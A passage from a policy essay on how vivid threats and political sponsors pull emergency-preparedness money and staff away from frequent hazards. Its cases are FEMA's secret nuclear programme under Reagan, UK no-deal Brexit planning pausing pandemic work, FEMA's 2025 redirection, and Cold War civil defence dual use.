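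A tweet shows what someone chose to discuss and in what tone, but a person can stay worried without posting. People may also have put climate change aside on purpose. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) lists this "rational prioritization" as a rival explanation to the finite pool of worry. Someone who decides that a virus needs attention this month and the climate can wait has not run out of worry, but would tweet much like someone who had.

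The surveys may understate any decline in concern about climate change, because asking about a risk draws attention to it. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist, found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk for just a moment made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing, as reported in CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). A survey question could therefore bring back some of the concern that respondents had stopped feeling from day to day.

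The evidence that attention is limited is fairly good, but the evidence that worry is limited is weak. Attention matters more for an emergency office. A county director can be as worried about floods as ever and still spend the week on grant applications for bomb detectors. Polls may show that the public is still concerned about floods, but that concern helps the flood programme only if someone has time to act on it.

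The total amount of attention can grow. Bryce and colleagues found that total risk news in the US outlets they studied grew by 72% during the pandemic, which means much of the Covid-19 coverage added to other risk news instead of replacing it. Opioids and women's health still received less coverage than before, just as some subjects lost funding after 2001 even though total budgets grew.

### New to the public or new to the budget

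A threat can be new because it is unfamiliar, in Slovic's sense that people have never met it and scientists understand it poorly. It can also be new because no office, budget line or group of grant recipients deals with it yet. Smallpox in 2002 was new in both ways to most American health workers, even though the disease is ancient. Influenza was familiar to everyone in 2005, but the country had done little to prepare for a pandemic strain. Anthrax was still unfamiliar to most doctors by then, although it had a large and settled programme.

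Each kind of newness attracts money for a different reason. Unfamiliar threats raise more fear. Where no programme exists, legislators can easily see the gap, and a new office is easier to announce than a 5% increase for an old one. Filling a gap can also make economic sense, because the first vaccine for a disease may save more lives than the next improvement to a programme that already works.

Once Congress has funded a programme, its staff and grant recipients will defend it. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, each new threat should push the previous one aside, whereas if existing programmes matter more, money should stay with the older threat for some time after public attention has moved.

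The economist Anthony Downs described how attention moves in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about environmental policy. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

- A problem exists, and may be severe, but only experts and interest groups notice it.
- A dramatic event alarms the public, who are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
- People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
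- Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or frightened of the subject, and often another issue is entering its second stage.
- The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals, but the offices and programmes created earlier often continue.

Downs thought the cycle applied best to problems that most people don't suffer from most of the time. *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (Duck of Minerva, 2020) describes a shorter version, in which governments swing between fear during an outbreak and apathy after it, and cognitive biases keep the cycle going. Downs's account includes a reason that a theory about biases leaves out, which is that people may lose interest because they have learned what solving the problem would require. That can be a reasonable response.

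### From anthrax to Covid-19

The health emergencies that followed the anthrax letters show how much attention a threat could draw just by being new. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023) traces these emergencies in order. Lurie led the federal health department's preparedness office from 2009 to 2017, so she is partly judging her own work, though the article is critical of the whole period.

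| Emergency | What the government added or used | What lapsed or stayed weak |
|---|---|---|
| Avian influenza, 2005 | Hundreds of millions of dollars for pandemic vaccines; new planning duties for states | No stable funding for routine public health |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | Stored eggs for making vaccine, bought after 2005 | No major policy change afterwards |
| Ebola, 2014 | A public health office at the National Security Council and a pandemic playbook | Slow progress on global coordination |
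| Zika, 2015–16 | Early vaccine development | Federal vaccine money withdrawn when the epidemic subsided |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Contracts for several vaccines at once | Testing, data systems and the health workforce |

SARS, which is not in the table, is the most useful case. It spread in 2003 and was new, frightening and natural. The next year, Congress passed the BioShield Act, which provided billions of dollars for drugs and vaccines. Yet the money went to agents that DHS had determined to be terrorist threats, such as smallpox, anthrax and botulinum toxin. Bioterrorism was the older threat, but it had a programme and the department's backing. SARS had infected very few people in the United States, which may also have limited its effect on Congress.

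Avian influenza drew federal money without causing a pandemic or an outbreak among Americans. After it made global headlines in 2005, President Bush took up the danger of a natural pandemic and Congress paid for vaccines. In 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created an agency to develop countermeasures against both natural and man-made threats. The new work supplemented the biodefence programme, but state health departments had to write pandemic influenza plans as a condition of grants they already received. Unless those grants grew to match, staff who wrote the plans had less time for anthrax.

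Responses to later threats mostly drew on what had been paid for during earlier ones, as one would expect from GAO's list of shared capabilities. Eggs bought for avian influenza were used to make the H1N1 vaccine. Research on SARS helped scientists choose a vaccine target for Covid-19, and the search for better influenza vaccines had advanced the mRNA technology used in some Covid-19 vaccines.

Ebola received less coverage than its reputation suggests. Sharfstein and Lurie describe breathless coverage and a national panic after two health workers caught the virus in Dallas. But Bryce and colleagues found that neither Ebola in 2014 nor H1N1 in 2009 received coverage comparable to that of their 14 main events. Neither outbreak changed public health much. Widely remembered headlines alone may not show that a threat was vivid.

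Zika closely fits Downs's later stages, since vaccine money disappeared with the epidemic. That money may have been useful elsewhere, but a half-developed vaccine is of little use to the next person infected. Only the budget transfers of 2016 can show whether the Zika response also took money from Ebola programmes or state preparedness grants.

Routine public health weakened throughout, but these threats were not the main cause. States and localities cut it dramatically after the 2008 financial crisis, and tens of thousands of workers lost their jobs. Sharfstein and Lurie deny that policymakers "directly harmed" wider public health by paying for preparedness. They blame officials for wrongly assuming that existing laboratories, data systems and staff were adequate, and for building special programmes on top of them. Some preparedness offices had closets full of new computers while the budgets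 of other divisions in the same health department fell every year.

Congress probably would not have given the preparedness money to clinics instead, because no event had drawn leaders' attention to routine work. The 2003 smallpox campaign is the clearer case of direct harm.

The neglect of ordinary health departments still did harm. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored the United States 83.5 out of 100 for readiness, the highest in the world. President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference in February 2020. A little over two years later, more than a million Americans had died of Covid-19. Vaccines came quickly, but contact tracing, case reporting and persuading people to get vaccinated depended on these departments, which a decade of emergencies had done little to strengthen.

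### When a rare threat should win

None of this shows that vivid threats get too much money. Finding out would require comparing the benefits of spending on vivid and frequent threats.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion a year on one of two programmes. One reduces the chance of an attack that would cost $100 billion, and the other reduces storm damage, which averages $10 billion a year. The attack programme breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by one percentage point, because 1% of $100 billion is $1 billion. The storm programme breaks even if it prevents 10% of the damage.

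One percentage point sounds easier than 10%, but that depends on how likely the attack was to begin with.

| Yearly chance of attack without the programme | Expected yearly loss | Share of the risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $5 billion | 20% |
| 2% | $2 billion | 50% |
| 1% | $1 billion | 100% |
| 0.5% | $0.5 billion | Cannot break even |

If the yearly chance of an attack is 10%, the attack and storm programmes have to be equally effective to be justified, but at 1% the attack programme has to work perfectly. Long records of damage support the storm programme, while the case for the attack programme depends on a probability that nobody knows, so a small change in that estimate can reverse the decision.

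Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this method to US homeland security spending in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They put the increase in spending since 2001 at about $75 billion a year and assumed that it cut the risk of attacks by 45%. They calculated that, to pay for itself, the increase would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, that would otherwise have succeeded. Each would be like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010 and cost about $100 million. They concluded that most of the money was wasted.

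The reply is that whether the spending breaks even depends almost entirely on the size of the attack. The number of attacks a year needed to break even is $75 billion divided by 45% of the loss from each attack. At $100 billion an attack, the spending breaks even if there would otherwise be about 1.7 attacks a year, which is still implausible. If terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion, the spending would break even at one attack every 30 years. Mueller thinks a terrorist nuclear bomb is extremely unlikely, and he may be right, but counting small bombings does little to settle the odds of such an extreme event.

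Past frequency is only a limited guide to the danger. If the yearly chance of such an attack were one in 30, the country would have only about an 18% chance of getting through 50 years without one, so half a century without an attack is some evidence that the odds are lower. If the chance were one in 1,000, however, the country would get through 50 years unharmed 95% of the time, and the record would look the same as if the danger were zero. Yet a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $5 trillion amounts to an average loss of $5 billion a year, half the average storm damage in the example. The lack of attacks may also be due to security measures that worked, and the record may be out of date because attackers have acquired new weapons.

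Surprise can also be a good reason to change priorities. A simple way to estimate the chance of an event in a given year is to add one to the number of years in which it has happened, add two to the number of years observed, and divide the first sum by the second. If a city has had floods in 25 of the past 50 years, the estimate for next year is 50%, and another flood raises it to 51%. If the city has had no attacks in those 50 years, the estimate is 1.9%, and one attack doubles it to 3.8%. A government that changes its plans more after a first attack than after a 26th flood may therefore be learning from the event. The doubling hardly justifies an eighteenfold increase in spending, though an attack can also show that the worst case is larger than anyone had planned for.

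Birkland argues that the possibility of catastrophic terrorism distorts federal decisions by receiving more weight than any community's risk of attack warrants, compared with its risk of natural disaster. He also says that the risk of terrorism is not yet well understood, which makes the size of the distortion hard to know. His argument is strongest for individual places, because an attack somewhere in the country may be likely enough to justify a national programme even though floods are the greater danger in nearly every town that receives its grants.

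The break-even test has to cover the next purchase as well as the whole programme. A region's first specialist team for chemical attacks may be worth a great deal, and the tenth very little. Even a convincing national case for counterterrorism would not show that Shelby County, Alabama, needed its chemical warfare suits more than an operations centre.

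## Can a political sponsor redirect an agency without a disaster?

After September 2001, terrorism became vivid and gained powerful sponsors at the same time, so we can't tell from that period which of the two redirected the money. A better test is an agency that changed direction without a recent disaster. One small example is FEMA's Office of National Preparedness, which President Bush ordered created four months before the attacks. Larger examples are FEMA under Ronald Reagan, the British government's preparations for leaving the European Union, and FEMA in 2025.

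Perrow argued in *Using Organizations* that organisations are tools, which their masters need not use for their official purpose. A president who controls an emergency agency can use it to prepare for floods, but also to find jobs for political friends, look tough on terrorism or spend money in ways that favour business. Perrow thought the Bush administration might have done all three. He noted that much of the counterterrorism money went to companies, while money for natural disasters was more likely to pay for training local crews, from which few companies profit.

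Kingdon's policy windows depend partly on events, but Perrow's theory is that an agency changes course when the politicians who control it change, whether or not the threat does. He applied it to Reagan, Clinton and George W. Bush. Reagan's turn towards nuclear war is a better test of the theory than Clinton's turn towards natural disasters, because the Cold War had ended before Clinton took office and so the danger had changed too.

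One weak point in the theory is the phrase "official purpose". Perrow called disaster relief FEMA's main goal and nuclear attack a secondary one. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Coping with Catastrophe* (1993), a review that Congress ordered after Hurricane Andrew, instead described preparing for nuclear war as a critical mission of the agency since its founding. Reagan could therefore point FEMA at nuclear war without misusing it, because that was already one of its purposes. An all-hazards agency is easier to redirect than one with a single task because its charter covers every hazard but rarely sets their relative priority, so a president can change the priorities without a new law.

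### FEMA's secret programme

In 1982 Reagan issued a classified directive that, according to Perrow, effectively linked FEMA with the military and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy. A small division of FEMA, the National Preparedness Directorate, began to develop a communications network to keep the government working after a nuclear attack. Perrow also repeats claims that FEMA planned internment camps and kept files on left-wing activists. Some of his sources for these claims are writers hostile to the security agencies, so the claims are less certain than what is known about the budget.

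The public learned the scale of the programme in February 1993, six months after Hurricane Andrew, when Cox Newspapers published a computer-assisted investigation of FEMA's spending. *Agency preoccupied with doomsday plan* (Lipman and Jaspin, 1993) described a fleet of 300 vehicles in five mobile units, which FEMA kept at sites from Washington state to Georgia. The units could run for a month without support. They carried generators big enough to power an airport terminal and a tanker that could siphon fuel from surviving petrol stations. Oliver North, then a White House national security aide, had helped set up the programme. Only 20 members of Congress were cleared to know about it, and it appeared in each year's budget as a single line.

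Lipman and Jaspin calculated that between 1982 and 1991 FEMA spent more than $1.3 billion on this programme and nearly $1.6 billion on related national security work. It spent $243 million, about a twelfth of that total, on preparing for hurricanes, earthquakes and floods over the same period. Kramer's 12 to 1 ratio for Reagan's early years probably comes from this investigation, though the investigation's figures cover a decade.

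The 12 to 1 ratio describes spending on preparation, where FEMA could choose what to prepare for, and excludes relief, which depends on the disasters that occur. Lipman and Jaspin wrote in one sentence that FEMA spent almost $12 on plans for nuclear war for every dollar spent on *responding* to natural disasters, but their ten-year total of $243 million can't include the aid that FEMA pays out after a disaster. The National Performance Review's *Executive Summary*, part of the Clinton administration's 1993 study of federal agencies, put FEMA's disaster relief money at $292 million for fiscal 1993 alone, before any emergency funding from Congress.

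The National Academy's figures are lower but support the same conclusion. In FEMA's operating plan for fiscal 1993, the National Preparedness Directorate had about 38% of the agency's staff and 27% of its budget, excluding the relief fund. FEMA had $535 million that year apart from disaster relief, so the directorate's share was about $144 million. Lipman and Jaspin's $1.3 billion averages $130 million a year, so the two estimates for the core programme are fairly close. The accounts differ in how much other work they include as preparation for war. Some of the "related" $1.6 billion may have paid for warning systems and local emergency offices that were also useful in a flood.

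FEMA's budget also grew fast enough under Reagan that the agency could have spent more on nuclear war without cutting anything else. U.S. Congress' *HUD Appropriations FY 1986* (1985), the record of a hearing on FEMA's budget, puts the cost of the agency's operating programmes at $267 million in 1981 and $460 million in 1985, a 72% rise that far outpaced inflation. The administration then proposed a cut for 1986 that would still have left these programmes $80 million above their 1981 level. It also wanted the National Flood Insurance Fund to borrow the $57 million needed for flood-plain management and flood insurance, so that Congress would no longer have to appropriate it.

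The National Academy's review contains evidence on both sides of whether natural hazards would have received the money if the secret programme had not. Congress paid for civil defence and federal preparedness out of the national security budget, and the reviewers doubted whether the domestic budget could support programmes of that size. Money that FEMA didn't spend on bomb-proof communications might have gone back to defence, just as NIAID said its biodefence money would have gone elsewhere. But some FEMA staff blamed the divisions in the agency on "dog-eat-dog" budgeting, in which congressional committees treated a request for one programme as a loss to another under a fixed ceiling. If those staff were right, the natural hazards programmes did lose money to the secret programme, though nobody has the figures to say how much.

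The loss of staff and attention is clearer. Lipman and Jaspin reported that nearly a third of FEMA's employees worked on the secret project, three times as many as worked on natural disasters.

### Why the equipment did not help in Florida

Mobile communications networks appeal to all-hazards planners because hurricanes also knock out telephones. After Hurricane Andrew, Homestead, Florida, had one working telephone. Its city manager pleaded for 100 hand-held radios, but the city never got them. FEMA instead sent vans that could exchange encrypted messages with military aircraft on the other side of the world.

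Lipman and Jaspin found that FEMA used parts of three mobile units in Florida, where the vans supplied electricity and 36 telephone lines to officials in Miami. Perrow's claim that the advanced system remained unavailable while FEMA bought walkie-talkies from an electronics chain therefore goes too far. The National Academy's reviewers were impressed by the directorate's people and equipment, which had also helped after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. But they quoted GAO's testimony to the Senate that FEMA hadn't used these resources fully after Andrew, partly because the federal disaster response plan had no procedure for calling on them.

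Secrecy was another major cause of the poor response in Florida, because most of the staff FEMA sent there didn't know what the agency owned. The National Performance Review's *Recommendations and Actions* reported that disaster staff, working almost around the clock, complained that people in the National Preparedness Directorate had done very little to help. The directorate's staff said nobody had asked them. FEMA also had a computer model that reportedly estimated the damage in South Florida to within 10% of the real figure, but nobody used it, because it was untested and FEMA had no routine for passing on such estimates.

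So a programme can have many dual-use capabilities on paper but few in practice. GAO's later list of 30 shared capabilities has the same limitation, since a capability is shared only if the people who need it know it exists and have the authority to use it.

FEMA's security culture outlasted its sponsors. Louis Giuffrida, the agency's first director under Reagan, had to resign in 1985 after the Justice Department brought a suit over contracts and spending. North had already gone. In November 1992 an internal board advised FEMA to cut the number of posts with security clearances from nearly 1,900 to about 300. By the following August, more than a year and a half after the Soviet Union dissolved, the number had risen slightly to 1,947, according to the National Performance Review.

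### Why FEMA was easy to move

Reagan met little resistance, perhaps because emergency management has, according to the National Academy's review, almost no natural constituency until an emergency happens. Farmers defend the farm programmes every year, but the people who will lose a house in next year's flood don't yet know it. The review also found more than 30 political appointees in this small agency, eight of whom needed Senate approval through five different committees. An appointee who disliked the director's plans could ask interest groups or committee staff to intervene.

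FEMA also had better access to the White House on civil defence than on disasters. Its director chaired a National Security Council committee that reviewed changes in civil defence policy. For disasters, the agency had only a liaison office that handled requests for declarations, much like any other domestic agency. One of the reviewers' interviewees said there was "no one to carry FEMA's water on the domestic side". A president who cared about floods would have had to create the kind of committee that already existed for nuclear war. Because FEMA lacked allies, sponsors could redirect it in quiet years, as could shocks such as the 2001 attacks.

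The reviewers and the Clinton administration's study both wanted FEMA to shift its emphasis to all hazards. The study was a new government's report on its predecessors, and the Cox investigation came out when FEMA's reputation was at its lowest, so neither had much reason to be generous. But FEMA's own security board also charged that secret work had divided the agency.

### Planning for a no-deal Brexit

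In Britain the displaced hazard was pandemic influenza, a potential catastrophe. For three days in October 2016, more than 950 representatives of government departments, health services, local emergency forums and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. They concluded that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told a committee of the National Security Council that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced.

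The government had meanwhile started to leave the European Union after the referendum of June 2016. Leaving without agreed terms would risk sudden disruption to ports, food supplies and medicines. The contingency planning for that outcome was codenamed Operation Yellowhammer. Much of it fell to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the small Cabinet Office team that also coordinated pandemic planning.

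The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, which the judge-led public inquiry published in July 2024, gives the sequence.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Ministers ask for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the lessons of Cygnus |
| August 2017 | The head of the secretariat warns that the Department of Health has not committed enough staff and money |
| April 2018 | Ministers report progress and plan a further 12 months of work, a year past the original deadline |
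| November 2018 | The board hears that no-deal planning has grown sharply; it then does not meet for a year |
| January 2019 | The secretariat pauses everything except no-deal planning and a few essential activities |
| November 2019 | The board meets again and officials speak of the need to "re-invigorate" it |
| January 2020 | The board meets as the new coronavirus spreads |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus are still incomplete |

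The pause affected important pandemic work. According to a progress table released as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the priority for the next year had been a single concept of operations, a document to connect the separate plans, but officials paused it for Yellowhammer. Jim Reed of the BBC wrote in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* that documents showed almost 20 strands of pandemic work at the Department of Health had slowed, paused or stopped, including plans to prepare care homes for severe influenza. Byline Times (2023) reported that two expert witnesses, including David Alexander, professor of risk and disaster reduction at University College London, believed no-deal planning had delayed or paused a "significant majority" of the pandemic work the government had begun in 2017.

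Scotland and Northern Ireland had similar trouble. Scotland's board met every two months until November 2018, then didn't meet again until June 2019, because officials were unavailable, because of Yellowhammer, or both. In Northern Ireland, the people updating plans for a surge of influenza patients did no-deal work throughout 2019 instead, and they hadn't resumed the updates when Covid-19 arrived.

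The inquiry found that the programme was already two years late and would have missed its deadline "whether Operation Yellowhammer intervened or not". The table supports this finding, since the Department of Health was short of staff more than a year before no-deal Brexit work took over. Northern Ireland's emergency planning office had been underfunded for years, and the Welsh government seems to have waited for the UK government to update a strategy from 2011. The committee that had asked for the pandemic work never met after February 2017, so that work had lost its sponsor before so many of the staff moved to Brexit.

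The missing work also may not have helped much against Covid-19. The board was planning for influenza, and its work plan left out three things the committee had raised, including keeping non-essential workers at home and more radical measures to slow transmission. Separately, the Department of Health had paused a study of quarantine in East Asia in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". The inquiry thought Britain should have invested in mass testing and contact tracing before the pandemic, but the board wasn't building either. Of the missing work, finished plans for care homes and hospitals would probably have helped most.

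Ministers defended the diversion. Oliver Dowden, who was at the Cabinet Office in 2019, told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Michael Gove agreed. The inquiry also heard that officials had learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. These capabilities are useful across threats, but they don't replace a plan for moving patients out of hospital without carrying infection into care homes, and extra staff in 2020 couldn't make up for the planning time lost in 2019.

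The sponsor was the cabinet, first under May and then under Boris Johnson, and it needed almost no formal powers to redirect the agency. It needed no new law and made no public decision that pandemics mattered less. In November 2018 the chair even reminded the board that giving priority to one subject shouldn't mean taking it away from others, but two months later the secretariat stopped most of its other work. Staff time is the easiest thing for a sponsor to move, and outsiders find that change the hardest to see because the board, the work plan and the official risk ranking all stay the same.

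The deadline, and not only political sponsorship, gave the government reason to plan for no deal. Britain was due to leave in March 2019, and later in October, and a no-deal exit on either date would have been an emergency within weeks. Any competent government would have planned for that. Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office told the inquiry that limited resources go to immediate risks before less imminent ones, and that at least 32 events since 2009 had forced such choices. But this government had also chosen the policy that created the risk, and it found money for thousands of extra staff to work on no deal while the team responsible for the country's gravest risk stayed small. The deadline therefore doesn't explain why the people planning for a pandemic had to do the no-deal work.

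### FEMA in 2025

The second Trump administration has used FEMA for its other priorities more openly than any other sponsor has used an emergency agency. On 18 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, on state and local preparedness. The stated reasoning was that states, towns and individuals understand their own risks best and should be responsible for preparedness, which would also save federal money. Among other reviews, the order told officials to move policy on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed one.

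The two approaches are compatible, since the law already requires FEMA's head to pursue a strategy that combines them. Whether the change favours floods or sabotage depends on whose estimate of risk officials use, and the order left that choice to later documents.

In April 2025 FEMA ended its Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme, which paid for work to reduce damage from future disasters, and cancelled applications from several earlier years. It called the programme wasteful and too political. States sued, arguing that Congress had provided the money for mitigation before disasters and that towns had already spent their own money designing flood defences. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for the states in December 2025. The cuts in George W. Bush's first term also fell on mitigation.

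Immigration was the sponsor's main priority. In August 2025, during hurricane season, the Department of Homeland Security temporarily reassigned some FEMA staff, many of them in human resources, to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hire 10,000 officers. The department said this would not harm FEMA's disaster work, but critics said FEMA was itself short-staffed. FEMA also handled about $600 million in grants for states to hold immigration detainees, but Congress had originally provided that money to shelter migrants, not for floods or storms. The staff transfer is therefore the clearer example of displacement. It was possible because FEMA and ICE had both been part of the department since its creation.

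The three levers met different amounts of resistance. The administration could lend out staff by internal instruction, but when it cancelled a programme that Congress had funded, it was taken to court. A sponsor who wants to avoid a fight will prefer reorganising the agency to changing its budget.

### Do sponsors only follow public fear?

A sceptic could say that these leaders were responding to voters, who feared nuclear war in the 1980s, shortages in 2019 and illegal immigration in 2024. If so, sponsorship is only the means by which vivid threats get funding.

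The secrecy of FEMA's programme in the 1980s is strong evidence that its sponsors were not seeking credit for calming the public, since even most members of Congress knew nothing about it. FEMA's public work on nuclear war met with scepticism. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Last Picture Show* describes a $4.2 billion programme, which FEMA announced in the early 1980s, to plan the evacuation of more than 400 cities if nuclear war seemed imminent. The agency's planners were frustrated that so many people questioned the value of civil defence. People may have been very frightened of nuclear war and still not have wanted this remedy.

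The demand for civil defence came from strategists and officials, who were themselves afraid of what the Soviet Union was building. Wayne Blanchard, a civil defence planner at FEMA, wrote that the subject had not aroused so much concern and controversy since the early 1960s. He traced the revival to talk of a massive Soviet civil defence effort, which some feared would let Moscow fight and perhaps win a nuclear war. Some advocates wanted the United States to match it, which the Central Intelligence Agency estimated would cost roughly $3 billion a year, more than six times the cost of all FEMA's operating programmes in 1985.

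That distinction preserves part of the sceptic's case. Presidents and advisers read the same headlines as everyone else and are no less prone to dread, so a threat may be most vivid to its sponsor. Oliver North and his colleagues spent their days thinking about nuclear war, and nobody in the White House had a similar job thinking about Homestead. Sponsorship can't be completely separated from vividness, but a threat does not have to be vivid to the public, since a few people with access to the president were enough to redirect the agency.

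The British case is harder to interpret because newspapers constantly covered the risks of a no-deal exit. But if public attention had set the priorities, ministers would probably have changed the official ranking or cut pandemic planning openly. Instead, the ranking stayed the same while staff moved. The exit date explains the timing of those moves better than any change in public fear.

The events of 2025 are the weakest evidence against the sceptic, because Trump had made immigration a central issue in an election he won and could claim that voters had asked for the shift. But winning on immigration did not give him a mandate to cancel flood defences, and the administration justified that cut by complaining about waste, not by citing a threat.

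Sponsors also seem able to do less without a disaster than after one. In four years under Reagan, the cost of all FEMA's operating programmes rose by 72%. In the four years after September 2001, the terrorism grants that GAO tracked grew about eighteenfold. The two figures count different things, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Congress had no event to react to in the early 1980s, and Reagan's officials mostly got their way by choosing what a moderately growing agency would work on. They could do that for a decade without most of the agency's own disaster staff knowing.

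## When have frequent hazards taken the money back?

While Reagan's officials were secretly preparing FEMA for nuclear war, state and local emergency managers were using much of the agency's ordinary civil defence money to plan for floods, storms and chemical spills. GAO's *Civil Defense* (1987) found that FEMA used its fiscal 1986 civil defence funds mainly to plan for natural and technological disasters, although Congress provided them chiefly to protect civilians from enemy attack. FEMA had acknowledged in July 1986 that the system had concentrated its limited money on peacetime disasters at the expense of attack preparedness.

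This is dilution, and it is one of the few cases of displacement that the responsible agency has admitted. FEMA had a motive to admit it, since Congress had refused the Reagan administration's requests for much larger civil defence budgets. But GAO's own tests of the spending gave the same result.

### How local officials won permission

The Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 defined civil defence as measures to limit the effects of an enemy attack on civilians (U.S. Code). The new federal agency first asked for $403 million, and Congress gave it $31.75 million (Blanchard 1986, *American Civil Defense 1945*). States and towns therefore paid for much of the work, and Washington had little leverage over how they did it. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia allowed their civil defence programmes to deal with natural disasters by 1955 (Roberts 2014, *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism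 for the Homeland Security Era*).

The public came to judge civil defence by storms. Portland, Oregon, closed its civil defence agency in 1963 after the agency performed poorly in a storm that killed 40 people. When Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the nuclear weapons scientist Edward Teller said a city unprepared for a hurricane could not be ready for a nuclear attack. City officials replied that they had given adequate warning, and both sides assumed that dealing with hurricanes was part of civil defence's job.

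Federal permission for dual use came later, after nuclear preparedness had lost its sponsors. Blanchard shows that civil defence budget requests fell from $358 million in President Johnson's first year to $77.3 million in his last. In 1970 John Davis, the head of the federal civil defence office, submitted the smallest request yet, $73.8 million, and began looking for a larger role in natural disasters. The Nixon administration made dual use official policy in 1972. Blanchard thinks the deciding reason was probably that year's arms treaty with the Soviet Union, which rested on the idea that neither side would attack if both remained vulnerable. Strong civil defence would have undermined it.

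In late 1975 the White House budget office decided that civil defence had become too concerned with peacetime disasters, which it considered a job for the states, and restricted federal aid for fiscal 1977 to attack preparedness. The record of a June 1976 hearing in the U.S. Congress includes the argument for dual use, that emergency staff could perfect their skills on the disasters most frequent in their areas and the country would not need a large force that did nothing but wait for war. Congress voted $87 million, more than the $76 million requested, but the "attack-only" rule stayed in force for the year. The episode was one reason state and local governments pressed for the single agency that became FEMA.

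Congress wrote dual use into the law in December 1981 (U.S. Code, 2014). It expanded the definition of civil defence to include peacetime disasters and allowed spending on them if that spending was consistent with, contributed to and did not detract from attack preparedness. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Management and Assistance* applies the same three conditions to the use of civil defence staff, materials and facilities.

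An auditor can check the first two conditions by looking at what an office bought, such as a siren that can warn of both tornadoes and missiles. The third is harder to check because it depends on what the office would have done otherwise. A planner who spends a month on a flood plan may have given up a month of nuclear planning, or there may have been no demand for nuclear planning that month.

FEMA then reorganised its civil defence work around functions common to all emergencies, such as warning, evacuation and shelter. House subcommittee chairmen thought the new system was the old nuclear programme under a new name, while the Senate Armed Services Committee warned FEMA not to use the money in ways incompatible with preparing for nuclear attack. GAO's findings for 1986 suggest that the senators had more reason to worry.

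### What a local planner does with nuclear money

GAO's *The Emergency Management Assistance Program Should Contribute More Directly To National Civil* (1982) describes a $44 million grant that covered up to half the cost of about 6,200 state and local civil defence posts. FEMA held local offices accountable for documenting their spending and meeting objectives they had set themselves. None of the ten states GAO visited used a formula to direct the money to places critical in a nuclear war. About 47 million people in such places lived in jurisdictions that received no money.

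A distant funder had named the threat, but the people spending the money dealt with other emergencies every month. Staff time could serve both purposes, which gave them wide discretion. Auditors could limit that discretion only partly. In a hypothetical county, for example, a planner costs $40,000 a year and works 1,800 hours, and the federal government and the county pay $20,000 each.

| Share of time on nuclear attack | Hours on attack | Hours on local hazards | Federal cost per hour on attack |
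|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 1,620 | $111 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 | $22 |
| 100% | 1,800 | 0 | $11 |

If the planner spends 10% of the year on nuclear attack, the county gets 1,620 hours of work on its own hazards for $20,000, or about $12 an hour, compared with $22 without the grant. At 50%, the county pays $22 an hour either way, so it gains nothing from the grant unless it also values the nuclear planning. If auditors require more than 50%, a county that cares only about floods should turn the grant down.

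Some places did stay out, and GAO found that having to pay half the cost discouraged them. It suggested that states ask for a smaller contribution from critical places that couldn't or wouldn't pay half. That would make joining more worthwhile, since if the federal government paid 75%, the county would break even with its planner spending 75% of the year preparing for attack. Work that helps with both attack and other hazards, such as an evacuation plan, also makes a stricter rule easier to accept.

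GAO also wanted tighter control. Its 1970s report *Civil Defense* had urged the Defense Department to review states' nuclear plans more thoroughly before giving them money. The 1982 report asked FEMA to set national objectives and make states judge local offices by them. Yet in 1987 GAO found that FEMA's regional offices were still awarding money to states whose plans didn't meet the required objectives.

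In February 1987, President Reagan directed officials to use civil defence funds for capabilities needed in an attack or in other disasters that affected national security. FEMA set up an Office of Civil Defense that May, less than five years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

### The end of the Cold War

The end of the Soviet threat did not immediately change FEMA or its culture of secrecy. James Lee Witt, who had run emergency management in Arkansas, became FEMA's director in 1993. According to Birkland, he took over an "adrift and dispirited" agency, steered it away from civil defence and emphasised cooperation between levels of government. The Midwest floods that year were the first major test of this approach. Witt used their aftermath to promote mitigation with state and local agencies. This led to Project Impact, a programme of community grants that the next administration ended.

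In October 1994 Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act and moved successor provisions into disaster relief law, as the U.S. Code shows. Emergency managers no longer had to show that a flood plan did not detract from preparing for war.

Witt deserves credit for how fast FEMA changed, but he had advantages that local civil defence directors lacked in 1976. The main threat had receded, Hurricane Andrew had just embarrassed the agency, and the president supported him. The nuclear programme's share of the budget had also become harder to defend.

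### Dual use after 2001

Terrorism preparedness had powerful political sponsors after 2001, so local officials could not simply redirect the grants to frequent hazards. They looked for purchases that would be useful for both. The 2005 GAO report lists the similarities that made this possible. A chemical attack resembles a chemical spill, a bombing resembles an industrial explosion, and sabotage of a dam causes a flood.

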